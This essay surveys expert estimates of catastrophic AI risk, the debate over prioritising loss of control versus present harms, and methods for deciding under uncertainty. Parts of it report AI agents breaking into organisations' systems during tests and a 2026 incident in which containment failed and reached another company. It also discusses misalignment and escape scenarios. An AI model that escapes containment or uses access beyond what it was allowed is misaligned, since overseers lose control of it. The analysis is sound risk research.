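Misalignment, in which AI pursues goals that conflict with human ones, isn't in the top five. The panel put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment at 9% with mitigation, 8 points lower than under business as usual (about 17%). The 17% is higher than the 12.8% for false information, even though false information has the higher mean severity. The panel must therefore have given more weight to milder outcomes for misalignment than for false information.

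Saeri and colleagues name misalignment among the risks on which the panel disagreed more. In their comments, some experts called it unlikely but potentially "rapidly catastrophic", and others thought it implausible with current kinds of AI.

The 17% is not an estimate of the chance of losing control of AI, because a misaligned system might do $100 billion of damage and then be shut down. Some routes to loss of control also fall under other categories, including those for dangerous capabilities and for people handing key decisions to AI.

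### What mitigation changed

Mean severity fell for all 24 risks in the mitigation scenario, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points. The chance of catastrophe fell most for dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics (10 percentage points each), weapons and cyberattacks (9 percentage points) and misalignment (8 percentage points), but it stayed at 5% or higher for every risk.

Five risks stayed above 10%. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and power centralisation remained from the original top five, while environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) replaced competitive dynamics and false information. Experts who commented on the two added risks said that data centres will go on using energy and that inequality is deeply rooted in the economy. The result for environmental harm is among the least reliable because at most 34 experts rated it.

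A large fall doesn't necessarily mean that a risk is easy to reduce. Saeri and colleagues point out that a risk that starts at 21% has more room to fall than one that starts at 11%.

The researchers described each scenario in only one sentence because they didn't want to anchor experts on a number, such as a share of national income, that few would know how to interpret. As a result, experts imagined different policies. One who rated unfair discrimination thought of bias audits, human oversight and compliance with basic regulation. Another, who rated false information, struggled to think of any affordable measure that would be enough. The figures therefore show that experts think reasonable efforts would help, but we can't use them to estimate what any particular law would achieve.

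### Who is exposed and who should act

The panel also rated how vulnerable different groups are to each risk and how responsible they are for dealing with it, on scales from 1 to 5. AI users and members of the public affected by AI had median vulnerability ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. Developers were mostly rated 3 or 4, because they face lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputations. Companies that supply computing power and data were mostly rated 2.

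Experts gave developers of general-purpose AI median responsibility ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, and gave governments, regulators and standards bodies ratings of 4 or 5 for most of them. Median ratings for affected members of the public were mostly 2 or 3. Among 14 sectors of the economy, experts thought information, finance and national security were the most exposed.

This split is not unusual. Airline passengers are the most exposed to a crash, while engineers and regulators are mainly responsible for preventing one. Saeri and colleagues argue that aviation closes the gap with compulsory standards, enforcement and liability, while the equivalents for AI are new or missing. Competition further weakens the incentives described earlier, because a developer that slows down for safety may lose business.

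Experts agreed much more on extreme ratings than on moderate ones. They met the study's test for consensus on 81% of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings but only 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones. (The test mainly required at least 90% of answers to fall within one point of the median.) They also disagreed about what the questions meant. On the security of AI systems, one expert objected that users suffer the harm, but the developer or the company running the system is the exposed party. On discrimination, another thought users should be more responsible than developers, and compared developers to knife makers, who would have to sell blunt knives if the law blamed them for stabbings.

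More data could settle some of the disagreement about exposure, but disagreement about responsibility is partly about values. The responsibility score also combined whether someone can act, whether they should, and how much they contribute to the harm, so a 5 for governments could mean any of these.

### Who was on the panel

The researchers could track the response rate for only some of the experts. They invited 826 people from their own database and through referrals, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. Other experts came through a public self-nomination form or professional networks.

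People who worry about AI may be more willing to answer three rounds of questions about it. Suppose half of the people invited put the chance of some catastrophe at 25% and half put it at 5%, for an average of 15%. If 30% of the worried half reply and 10% of the others do, the overall response rate is 20%, as in the study, but the average estimate among those who reply is 20% instead of 15%. Nobody knows whether worried people did reply more often or, if so, how much this raised the study's averages.

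Letting experts choose which risks to rate may have had a similar effect, since people often study a danger because it worries them. But their knowledge is also a good reason to ask them, and the researchers doubted that general forecasters could tell 24 technical risks apart. They accepted that forecasters' probabilities might be better calibrated.

About 79% of the experts whose region is known were from Europe or North America, and only 9 worked at a frontier AI company. The panel also finished in November 2025, months before AI agents broke into real organisations' systems during tests.

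### Deaths, dollars and democracy on one scale

The Delphi study's scale counts a risk as catastrophic from 1 million deaths or $100 billion of losses, which equates one death with $100,000. The framework of Wisakanto and colleagues equates one death with $10 million at most of its levels. At that rate, $100 billion is equivalent to only 10,000 deaths, a hundredth of the Delphi study's threshold for deaths.

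The question asked how likely each level of harm was "over the next 5 years", but didn't say whether to add up the losses or count only the largest event. The choice matters for risks that do their damage in small amounts. If experts add up the losses, $20 billion a year is enough to count as a catastrophe, and one expert argued that scams worldwide already cost more than that. An expert who adds up the losses from false information could therefore give a high chance of catastrophe while expecting only more of the fraud that exists today. Another might give the same probability with the collapse of democracy in mind, and the average wouldn't reveal the difference.

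The baseline is similarly uncertain. One expert asked whether harm meant the total damage AI does or the damage compared with a world without it. If a flawed medical formula leads to deaths, but the alternative is a blood test that many patients can't afford, the two definitions could give very different answers.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge other faults in the scale. After a trial, they raised the threshold for financial catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already did more than $10 billion of damage a year, but this left a $50 billion loss with no level of its own. They suspect that irreversible authoritarian rule belongs at the same level as more than 100 million deaths, not 1 million. They also think security disasters may be easier to fit to the scale than slow social change. The scale had no place for harm to AI systems, so they left AI welfare out of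 their charts and warned readers not to take its low rating to mean that it doesn't matter.

Mean severity has the same flaw as the score in a risk matrix, because it treats the step from level 3 to level 4 as equal to the step from level 4 to level 5. Suppose one risk is certain to cost $1 billion (level 4), while another has a 25% chance of costing $1 trillion (level 5) and a 75% chance of costing $10 million (level 3). The first ranks higher, with a mean severity of 4 against 3.5, even though its expected loss is $1 billion and the second's is about $250 billion.

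### Why the 18 probabilities can't be combined

If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

The study doesn't support this figure, because one disaster could count under several risks. If a developer in a race released a model too early, and terrorists used it to make a biological weapon that killed 2 million people, the attack would count under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. It might also count as a governance failure. In the extreme case, where all 18 risks led to the same disaster, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 10%.

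MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the researchers warned against combining the probabilities. The panel didn't estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe, and that chance can't be calculated from the answers because different experts rated different risks.

Even the number 18 could easily change. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for general readers, lists it first among its findings. But Saeri and colleagues explain that 10% is only a convenient reference level, and that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across it.

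### Why forecasting tournaments gave much lower figures

In the 2022 tournament described earlier, superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01%, and AI experts put it at 0.35%. The Delphi panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is about 60 times the tournament experts' figure. Much of the gap could come from the definitions. The tournament's threshold was the death of 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people, while the Delphi study's was 1 million deaths or $100 billion of damage. Someone could consistently believe that AI has a 20% chance of doing $100 billion of damage by 2030 and a 0.1% chance of killing 800 million people.

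The definitions may not fully explain the difference between the two sets of figures, because the panels were also different and AI progressed rapidly in the three years between them. But the figures don't contradict each other, and neither set can be used to check the other.

Saeri and colleagues say their results are within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms. That is a loose test, since a forecast of 2% would count as agreeing with an estimate of 20%. Their example, from the forecasting site Metaculus, is also about something different, namely whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of losses.

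### How the order depends on the question

The study also asked every expert to choose up to three of the 24 risks that worried them most. These were the most popular choices:

- weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%)
- power centralisation (23.5%)
- deliberate disinformation, surveillance and influence (22.1%)
- loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6%)
- dangerous capabilities (21.6%)

If everyone had chosen three risks at random, 12.5% of the panel would have chosen each risk on average. Just over a quarter chose the most popular risk, which is only about twice that share.

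Competitive dynamics and false information, both in the top five by severity, are missing from this list. The biggest contrast Saeri and colleagues mention is overreliance on AI, which ranks eighth by concern and twentieth by severity. They suggest that experts may be more aware of some risks outside their own field, or may care about things the severity scale doesn't capture. A person who depends on a chatbot for company may lose friends and confidence without any death or large financial loss, so the harm is hard to rate high on that scale. Neither rank is the correct one. The severity ranking is more useful to an official preparing for disasters, and the concern ranking may be more useful to a school deciding what to teach.

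MIT's *Delphi findings* uses the same data to rank the risks in several ways, including by chance of catastrophe, mean severity and the effect of mitigation. Presenting several rankings is more honest than presenting only one, but it also makes it easy for advocates to pick the one that suits them.

Three risks are in the panel's top five for both severity and concern: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and power centralisation. All three stay above 10% with mitigation. The first two overlap, so they are closer to one finding than two. The same panel produced all the rankings, so their agreement can't correct for a panel that was unusually worried to begin with. It does show that these three don't rank high only because of the severity scale, since experts didn't need the scale to choose their top concerns.

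The panel thought that the people most exposed to AI risks were not the ones most responsible for reducing them. This finding doesn't depend on the severity scale either, or on the true chance of a catastrophe.

The evidence for a fixed order beyond that is weak. Environmental harm is in the top group only when experts assume mitigation, and false information is there only when risks are ranked by mean severity. Misalignment ranks outside the top five for both severity and concern, but under business as usual experts give it about the same chance of catastrophe as competitive dynamics, which ties for first in severity.

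## Should loss of control take priority over harms already occurring?

People who agree on how AI risks rank can still disagree about which to work on first. Two officials could accept every figure from the Delphi panel, yet one might spend the next $1 million on keeping AI systems under human control and the other on fixing hospital software that misses sick patients. Some people put catastrophe first because of how much harm it could do, while others put present harms first because people are suffering them now. A third group thinks this is partly a false choice.

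### The case for catastrophe first

In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the superforecasters were the less worried group, and their median estimate for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%. With about 8 billion people alive, that is an expected loss of

0.0038 × 8 billion ≈ 30 million lives

before counting anyone who would have been born later. The AI experts' 3% gives 240 million. So even a fairly sceptical estimate implies an enormous expected loss.

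Extinction would also be final. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024), says that an existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". A company can withdraw a biased hiring tool and compensate the people it rejected, but extinction would leave nobody to learn from the mistake, so safeguards against it have to work the first time they are needed.

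Some forecasters think there is little time to build those safeguards. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, best known for a scenario of very fast AI progress, expects AI to begin improving itself in a loop within 2 to 10 years. The group argues that the most aggressive users will set the pace of adoption. Hospitals may spend years approving an official AI tool, but in one study the group cites, 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The group cares most about adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces, and thinks none of them will wait for the rest of the economy.

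The weak point in this case is that nobody knows how much the money would reduce the risk. Spending $1 billion on research would save 3 million expected lives if it cut the 0.38% chance by a tenth, but only 30 if it cut the chance by a millionth. Vast stakes alone therefore don't show that the next $1 billion should go to preventing extinction.

### The case for present harms first

In 2023 the editors of the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. *Big bang, low bar* quotes their view that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Someone who accepts that catastrophe is possible can still agree with the editors if they think effort should go where the victims, the cause and the remedy are known.

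Narayanan and Kapoor, who criticize extinction probabilities, give a good example of an existing harm in a passage that AI Futures Project quotes. A tool for predicting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, looked accurate in internal checks, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. An outside test can expose such a fault, a hospital can switch the tool off, and staff can count how many cases they catch afterwards. But someone who builds a safeguard against loss of control may never find out whether it saved anyone.

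*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* accepts that existential risks deserve some attention but objects to treating them as the most important. It argues that when wealthy countries do this, they can overlook people in poorer countries who are already being harmed by digital technology, and it points to misinformation campaigns in Kenya that came before today's language models.

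### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor rank the risks similarly, but for different reasons. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained tools under human control. They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, because companies must turn new models into products and then reorganise work around them. They also doubt that AI will become much more capable than people who use AI. If they are right, ordinary methods such as audits, limited permissions and automatic cut-offs should keep it under control.

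Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they consider. On their view, dangerous systems fail while the stakes are still low. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down and send it back for redesign long before anyone gave such a machine control of a factory. If AI is a normal technology, they consider the harms that come from people using it for their own ends, such as mass surveillance, rising inequality and the decline of the free press, "far more important" than the catastrophic risks.

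Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are concerned with more than AI's present harms. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they announced a move from writing about AI's present effects to writing about its medium-term future. Narayanan told Yascha Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that existential threats were a valid worry and that he was glad people were studying them. He and the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about how fast AI will change things and how hard it will be to control.

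Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves secret capabilities and needs separate treatment, but AI Futures Project names the military as one of the three adopters that matter most. The essay's argument, which relies on adoption being slow and careful, therefore doesn't cover one of the adopters that AI Futures Project expects to move quickly.

### Can smaller harms add up to a catastrophe?

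Kasirzadeh thinks the usual division between existential and social risks overlooks how one can lead to the other. She distinguishes two hypotheses. In the decisive one, an extremely capable AI causes a sudden event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In the accumulative one, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compares these disruptions to greenhouse gas emissions, which are individually trivial but significant in total.

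Her scenario is set in 2040. Fake, personalised messages have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals use household devices to attack power grids, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has removed almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to handle.

Problems in several systems can combine to make a disaster much more likely, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a country can survive a long blackout unless its emergency services, banks and public information all fail together. If each fails 10% of the time and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.1³ = 0.1%. If AI-related problems double each failure rate to 20%, the chance rises to 0.2³ = 0.8%, which is eight times as high. If the failures also trigger one another, the increase could be larger still.

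The hypothesis explains how a catastrophe could build up but doesn't show that one will. Kasirzadeh leaves open how to find the threshold beyond which recovery is impossible, and societies have recovered from wars and depressions that damaged many institutions at once. Narayanan and Kapoor share her concern about systemic harm but think it is unlikely to become existential. They also note that her account relies heavily on attackers, whereas they worry about the ordinary course of capitalism.

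*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) proposes a more modest version, in which today's systems could affect the danger from known sources of existential risk without having to cause a collapse alone. For example, AI could make a nuclear crisis more dangerous by flooding officials with false reports.

If either version is right, someone who cares only about extinction should still fund some work on present harms. That reasoning won't cover all of them, and Kasirzadeh says that not every social risk has existential implications. An unfair hiring tool, for example, probably brings no society closer to collapse, but the people it rejects still have a claim to better treatment.

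### How much should speculative evidence count?

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" if it might turn out to be zero once people know more. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was already either on course to hit or not, and further measurements settled which. Nuclear war isn't speculative in this sense, because no measurement taken today could show that the risk is zero.

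This distinction is useful, but it doesn't justify ignoring speculative risks. Astronomers responded to the 2% by measuring again, and they had years to do it. Suppose it would take eight years of research to find out whether advanced AI can be kept under control. Doing the research before deciding on costly safeguards makes sense if dangerous systems are 30 years away, but not if they are five years away, because the answer would come too late.

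The two sides' standards of evidence depend partly on their timelines. Narayanan and Kapoor have a timeline of decades, which leaves time to wait for better evidence. AI Futures Project, which has a timeline of 2 to 10 years, objects both to setting speculative risks aside and to waiting until risks are immediate before addressing them. Evidence about the speed of AI progress and adoption could narrow this disagreement even without new evidence about misalignment.

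### Do existential warnings distract people?

Critics of existential warnings often say the warnings draw attention away from harm AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings. Ratings of what AI is capable of causing use a scale from 1 to 5, and the others use a scale from 1 to 10.

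| | Study 1: 3,000 in the US | Study 2: 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Study 3: 4,800 in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is capable of causing existential harm | +0.28 | not reported | +0.25 |
| AI is capable of causing immediate harm | +0.18 | not reported | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The existential headlines made people more worried about existential harm. The only result that suggests distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2. It narrowly missed the usual standard of significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the many hypotheses they were testing, and it didn't recur in the larger Study 3. The published figures for Study 3 imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as Study 2's looks unlikely. In Study 3, people rated immediate harms as more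 likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

This is good evidence against the claim that a frightening headline makes people care less about bias or lost jobs. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of years of repeated warnings. Participants can also raise their scores for both kinds of risk, whereas a minister with one slot for a bill, or a foundation with a fixed sum to give away, has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly treats funding, expertise and regulatory attention as open questions.

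The people who most want action on extinction may need campaigns about harms already occurring. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting public pressure, and that concern rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. A law passed in response to these more concrete concerns could still include safeguards against loss of control.

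### What worries AI researchers most

Warnings about existential risk do not seem to have crowded out other worries among AI researchers, the group where this would be most likely because they have probably heard more of these warnings than anyone. University College London asked researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam, autumn 2025) reports the 3,718 answers, which Karanam sorted by hand, but does not give the dates of the survey. Only 3.4% named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by other misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%).

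The 3.4% depends partly on how she grouped the answers. She counted worries about alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) as separate categories. Adding these to the 3.4% gives at most 10.4%, about the same as malicious use. Combining other categories would raise their totals too. Nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one of malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use.

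The question also asked what worried people most, which isn't the same as how likely or how bad they thought each danger was. Hoes and Gilardi cite a different survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as extinction. Both results can be true, because a researcher who is certain that AI will spread misinformation and puts extinction at 5% might well name misinformation as their main worry and still want governments to spend a great deal on preventing extinction.

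The survey is therefore strong evidence that few researchers think of extinction first, but it provides little evidence about how to divide a budget. The researchers also answered before the agent incidents of 2026.

### Are money and laws in competition?

The two causes compete for money when they draw on the same budget. Suppose a foundation spends $50 million a year on discrimination by AI. If a new donor gives $20 million for research on loss of control, the discrimination programme loses nothing. If the foundation takes that $20 million out of the programme's budget, the programme loses 40% of its funding. Testing the distraction claim would require following grants and staff over several years to see which usually happens.

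Governments have not consistently prioritized catastrophic risks. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?* reports that international conferences focused on AI safety in 2023 and 2024, but policymakers turned away from existential risks at the Paris summit in 2025. Brookings approves of this shift and wants most effort to go to urgent risks, as long as policymakers also understand the existential one. According to CSIS's *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation*, supporters of the EU's AI Act considered discrimination a greater threat than extinction when the European Parliament passed its version of the law. The EU's later Code of Practice nevertheless named loss of control as one of four systemic risks.

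In the United States, state legislators introduced 700 bills related to AI in 2024 and passed dozens of them, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. The federal government has done less. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) criticizes it for not yet taking concrete action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. If that is right, Washington neglected present harms more because it did little about AI in general than because it gave priority to loss of control.

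Several safeguards would help with both kinds of harm, though some would help with one at the expense of the other:

| Safeguard | Effect on harms already occurring | Effect on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Giving AI agents only the access they need | Fewer leaks and deleted files | Fewer ways for an agent to spread |
| Compulsory reports of incidents | Shows who is being hurt | Shows early failures of containment |
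| Bias audits | Finds unfair decisions | Little |
| Stopping the release of powerful open models | May concentrate the market in a few firms | Delays the spread of dangerous systems |

The camps clash over the last row of the table. Narayanan and Kapoor think that limiting powerful AI to a few companies might help to contain a superintelligence but would worsen the harms they expect from concentrated power. They prefer to build resilience, the ability to withstand attacks and recover from them, partly by giving defenders wide access to AI. They concede that if they are wrong about superintelligence, wide access could release something nobody can withdraw. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* is right about much of the table, but not about this row, because a government can't both release and withhold the same model.

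### Does irreversibility deserve extra weight?

People who would put catastrophe first argue that permanence is a reason for caution in addition to the number of deaths. That seems right for society as a whole, because a society that survives one mistake can still correct later ones. But present harms can also be permanent for the people who suffer them. If a patient dies because software missed her sepsis, she is not helped when the hospital replaces the software a year later.

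Precautions can also be hard to reverse. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that licences for AI models would lead to a lasting expansion of government power over what people may build and publish. They admit that this doesn't always happen. The US government restricted encryption software in the 1990s, then relaxed the restrictions after court rulings and executive action. A government can repeal a licensing law more easily than it can regain control of AI, which gives some extra weight to preventing loss of control. The amount of extra weight depends on whether permanent loss is a real possibility, and this argument is no substitute for evidence that it is.

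### What 2026 changed

The attack on Hugging Face in July gave those who put catastrophe first their best evidence so far that containment can fail. It also bears on Narayanan and Kapoor's example of the robot and the paperclips. OpenAI did stop, and it tightened its controls, much as they would predict. But their argument assumes that early failures happen where little is at stake, and this one began inside a test and reached another company. In an essay published in May, which mostly concerns misuse, they had already accepted that AI might give attackers the advantage for a time and put schools, hospitals and power grids at risk.

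Warnings from inside the industry followed in September. TheWrap reported that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had resigned and said that AI's own developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. The Indian Express' *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction* adds that another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, and that the company's chief executive called for slower development. These statements show what some insiders believe but give no new reason to think they are right. The Indian Express columnist distrusts the numbers but still supports precaution, arguing that people need to be able to stop a system whatever its chance of ending the world.

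Others saw the same month as proof that safety fears distract from harms already occurring. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, complains that these fears "completely hijacked" the policy debate, as they have at least once a year since a 2023 open letter called for a pause in AI development.

### What would change their minds?

Narayanan and Kapoor have published predictions that make their view easier to test than most. They expect that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology* claims that events have falsified such predictions or soon will. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money.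 This counts against the prediction about persuasion but doesn't quite refute it, because Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected that people often give to charity willingly. Their view would be more clearly refuted if AI could talk people into serious sacrifices, or if it were rapidly adopted in high-stakes work with little oversight, since they name the speed of adoption as something to watch.

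AI Futures Project bases its case on the expectation that AI will improve itself within 2 to 10 years. The group would lose its main reason for urgency if AI systems did most AI research for several years and progress stayed gradual. If people tried hard to shut down an AI agent and couldn't, that would be strong evidence for giving priority to loss of control, and it should shift the views of even those who now put present harms first.

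The accumulative hypothesis is harder to test, but researchers could record how long power grids, banks and public services take to recover from disruptions as they come to rely on AI. If recovery times stayed flat or fell, there would be less reason to fear that small harms were adding up.

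## How can decisions be made when probabilities cannot be trusted?

Two people can disagree by a factor of ten about how likely an AI system is to be dangerous and still agree on what to do with it. Whether they agree depends partly on how bad the consequences of each choice would be if it turned out to be wrong. Methods for deciding under deep uncertainty, when analysts don't know the probabilities or can't agree on them, make use of this. Some require only a rough range for the probability, and others require none.

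### Expected loss and regret

Suppose a company has built an AI system that is either benign or hazardous. It can deploy the system, delay to test it, or stop the project. The losses are invented and in millions of dollars:

| Choice | Loss if benign | Loss if hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 0 | 1,000 |
| Delay to test | 10 | 100 |
| Stop | 50 | 20 |

The tests cost 10. If the system is hazardous, there is also a 9% chance that they miss the problem and the company loses the full 1,000, which adds 90 to the expected cost. Stopping costs more when the system is benign, because the company gives up a product that would have worked.

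If *p* is the chance that the system is hazardous, the expected losses are

Deploy: 1,000*p*

Delay: 10 + 90*p*

Stop: 50 − 30*p*

Deploying has the lowest expected loss when *p* is below 10/910 ≈ 1.1%, delaying when *p* is between that and 40/120 ≈ 33%, and stopping when *p* is higher. Two people who put the chance at 2% and 20% should therefore both want to delay, and they don't have to settle which of them is right.

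Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, ignores probabilities. Regret is the difference between the loss from a choice and the loss from the best choice, given how things turned out. If the system is hazardous, deploying it leads to a loss of 1,000, while stopping, the best choice, leads to a loss of 20, so deploying has a regret of 980.

| Choice | Regret if benign | Regret if hazardous | Maximum regret |
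|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 0 | 980 | 980 |
| Delay to test | 10 | 80 | 80 |
| Stop | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The rule picks the choice with the smallest maximum regret, which is to stop.

Compared with stopping, delaying reduces the loss by 40 if the system is benign and increases it by 80 if the system is hazardous. Delaying therefore has the lower expected loss whenever a benign system is more than twice as likely as a hazardous one. Minimax regret compares only the worst regrets, 80 for delaying and 50 for stopping, so it recommends stopping even if the chance of a hazard is one in a million. It is a cautious rule for people who know nothing about the probability, but ignoring the probability is wasteful for people who know something about it.

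Both results depend on the assumed losses. If the loss from a catastrophe were 10,000, the loss from delaying a hazardous system would be 910, and delaying would be the best choice only if the probability of hazard were between about 0.1% and 4.3%. The person who says 20% would then want to stop and would no longer agree with the person who says 2%. Minimax regret would still favor stopping. But if the catastrophe loss were left at its original value and the loss from stopping a benign system were 90 instead of 50, minimax regret would favor delaying, and the two people would still agree.

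Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change which option minimax regret selects. Suppose the company could release the system with no monitoring at all, which would gain 40 if the system were benign and lose 2,000 if it were hazardous. This option has a maximum regret of 1,980, so the rule rejects it. But stopping a benign system now also means missing a gain of 40, which raises the regret of stopping to 90, and the rule selects delaying instead.

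### The precautionary principle

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, an environmental agreement from 1992. Governments agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it.

In the example, the company could not justify deploying at once because nobody had proved the system hazardous. The principle leaves open whether the company should delay or stop, though, and deciding which measures are cost-effective requires some estimate of what they would achieve. Stronger versions avoid this by requiring the developer to show that a system is safe before anyone may use it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong precaution, taken literally, forbids every option, because doing nothing is risky too.

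The Dispatch's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) urges caution about artificial general intelligence on the grounds that nobody knows whether it is possible, or whether people could control it or survive its arrival. This ignorance is a good reason not to rush, but it is less helpful for deciding how long to wait or what evidence would be enough to go ahead.

### Plans that work in many futures

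In robust decision making, analysts use a computer to test a plan against a great many possible futures, find the conditions that make it fail, change the plan and test it again. They want a plan that does acceptably well in most futures, even if another would do better in the most likely one. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) set out the approach at RAND in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. They asked which actions today would serve our long-term interests, rather than what the long-term future will bring.

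The company might begin by setting a limit on its losses, say 150. Deploying a hazardous system would exceed that limit. Delaying stays within it as long as the tests miss no more than 14% of hazards, since 10 + 0.14 × 1,000 = 150. So the company can measure how good its tests are, perhaps by planting known faults and counting how many the testers catch, rather than argue about whether the system is hazardous.

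Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to governments in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They object to the usual practice of ranking risks by likelihood and impact and then preparing for the top few. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's list from 2008 to 2020, but the UK hadn't prepared for a disease that people could spread without symptoms, such as COVID-19.

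The pilot uses 28 scenarios of loss of control, concentration of power, and AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks. To vary the scenarios, the team chose three yes-or-no features for each kind of crisis, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and looked for scenarios covering every combination. For each scenario, they then asked whether each possible government action would help, whether officials could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it.

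Next, they ranked the government's capabilities under five decision rules. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under nearly all of them. The exception was a rule that counted only actions able to change the course of a crisis. It ranked containing AI systems already in use first, because containment could change the course of the crisis in 32% of scenarios, compared with only 4% for mobilising institutions. If most rules do give similar rankings, a government could begin preparing before deciding how cautious to be.

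That condition remains very uncertain, because the team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities on its list, mostly by its own judgement, and none more than twice. Even without probabilities, the ranking depends on how many scenarios the team writes about each kind of risk, because each scenario counts equally. A team that wrote twice as many cyber scenarios would give cyber attacks more weight without claiming that they were more likely. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this and mention a US planning exercise in which 12 of the 15 scenarios were about terrorism.

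### Changing course at agreed signs

An adaptive plan includes the conditions for changing it. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) suggests a climate policy that cuts emissions but has a safety valve to limit the cost. Planners choose signposts to watch, decide which readings would call for a change, and prepare the response in advance. Dutch flood planners work this way, according to Mengesha and colleagues. In AI, the nearest equivalents are the capability thresholds at which developers promise stronger safeguards.

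The company's decision to delay is the start of such a plan, but an agreement to test may not survive the test results. Suppose the tests catch 91% of hazardous systems and wrongly flag 10% of benign ones. Bayes' theorem gives each person's new estimate, and the last column assumes that the same losses apply to the next decision:

| Estimate before the tests | Result | Estimate after the tests | Best choice by expected loss |
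|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Clean | 0.2% | Deploy |
| 2% | Flagged | 16% | Test again |
| 20% | Clean | 2.4% | Test again |
| 20% | Flagged | 69% | Stop |

The two people agreed to delay, but they disagree about what to do next whatever the result. If they had agreed beforehand to stop after a flag and deploy after two clean results, neither could reopen the question once the result was known. Each would have accepted a rule slightly different from the one they preferred, which is probably easier before anyone knows who will benefit from the compromise.

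Agreed signs can still fail in practice. Mengesha and colleagues warn that disagreement over where a threshold lies, or whether a system has crossed it, can block action, as has happened in climate negotiations. It also matters who judges whether a sign has appeared, because a company with a product to launch has an incentive to interpret the evidence in its own favor.

### Imagining that the attack has happened

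In a pre-mortem, a team assumes that a project has already failed and works out how. Because the failure is assumed, nobody has to agree on its probability first.

In 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published a pre-mortem of an imagined AI-enabled terrorist attack that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. Some AI laws use the same thresholds. Stephen Casper, one of its authors, explained the pre-mortem in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* The team wanted to help prevent such an attack or, if that failed, to have an informed discussion ready to help prevent another.

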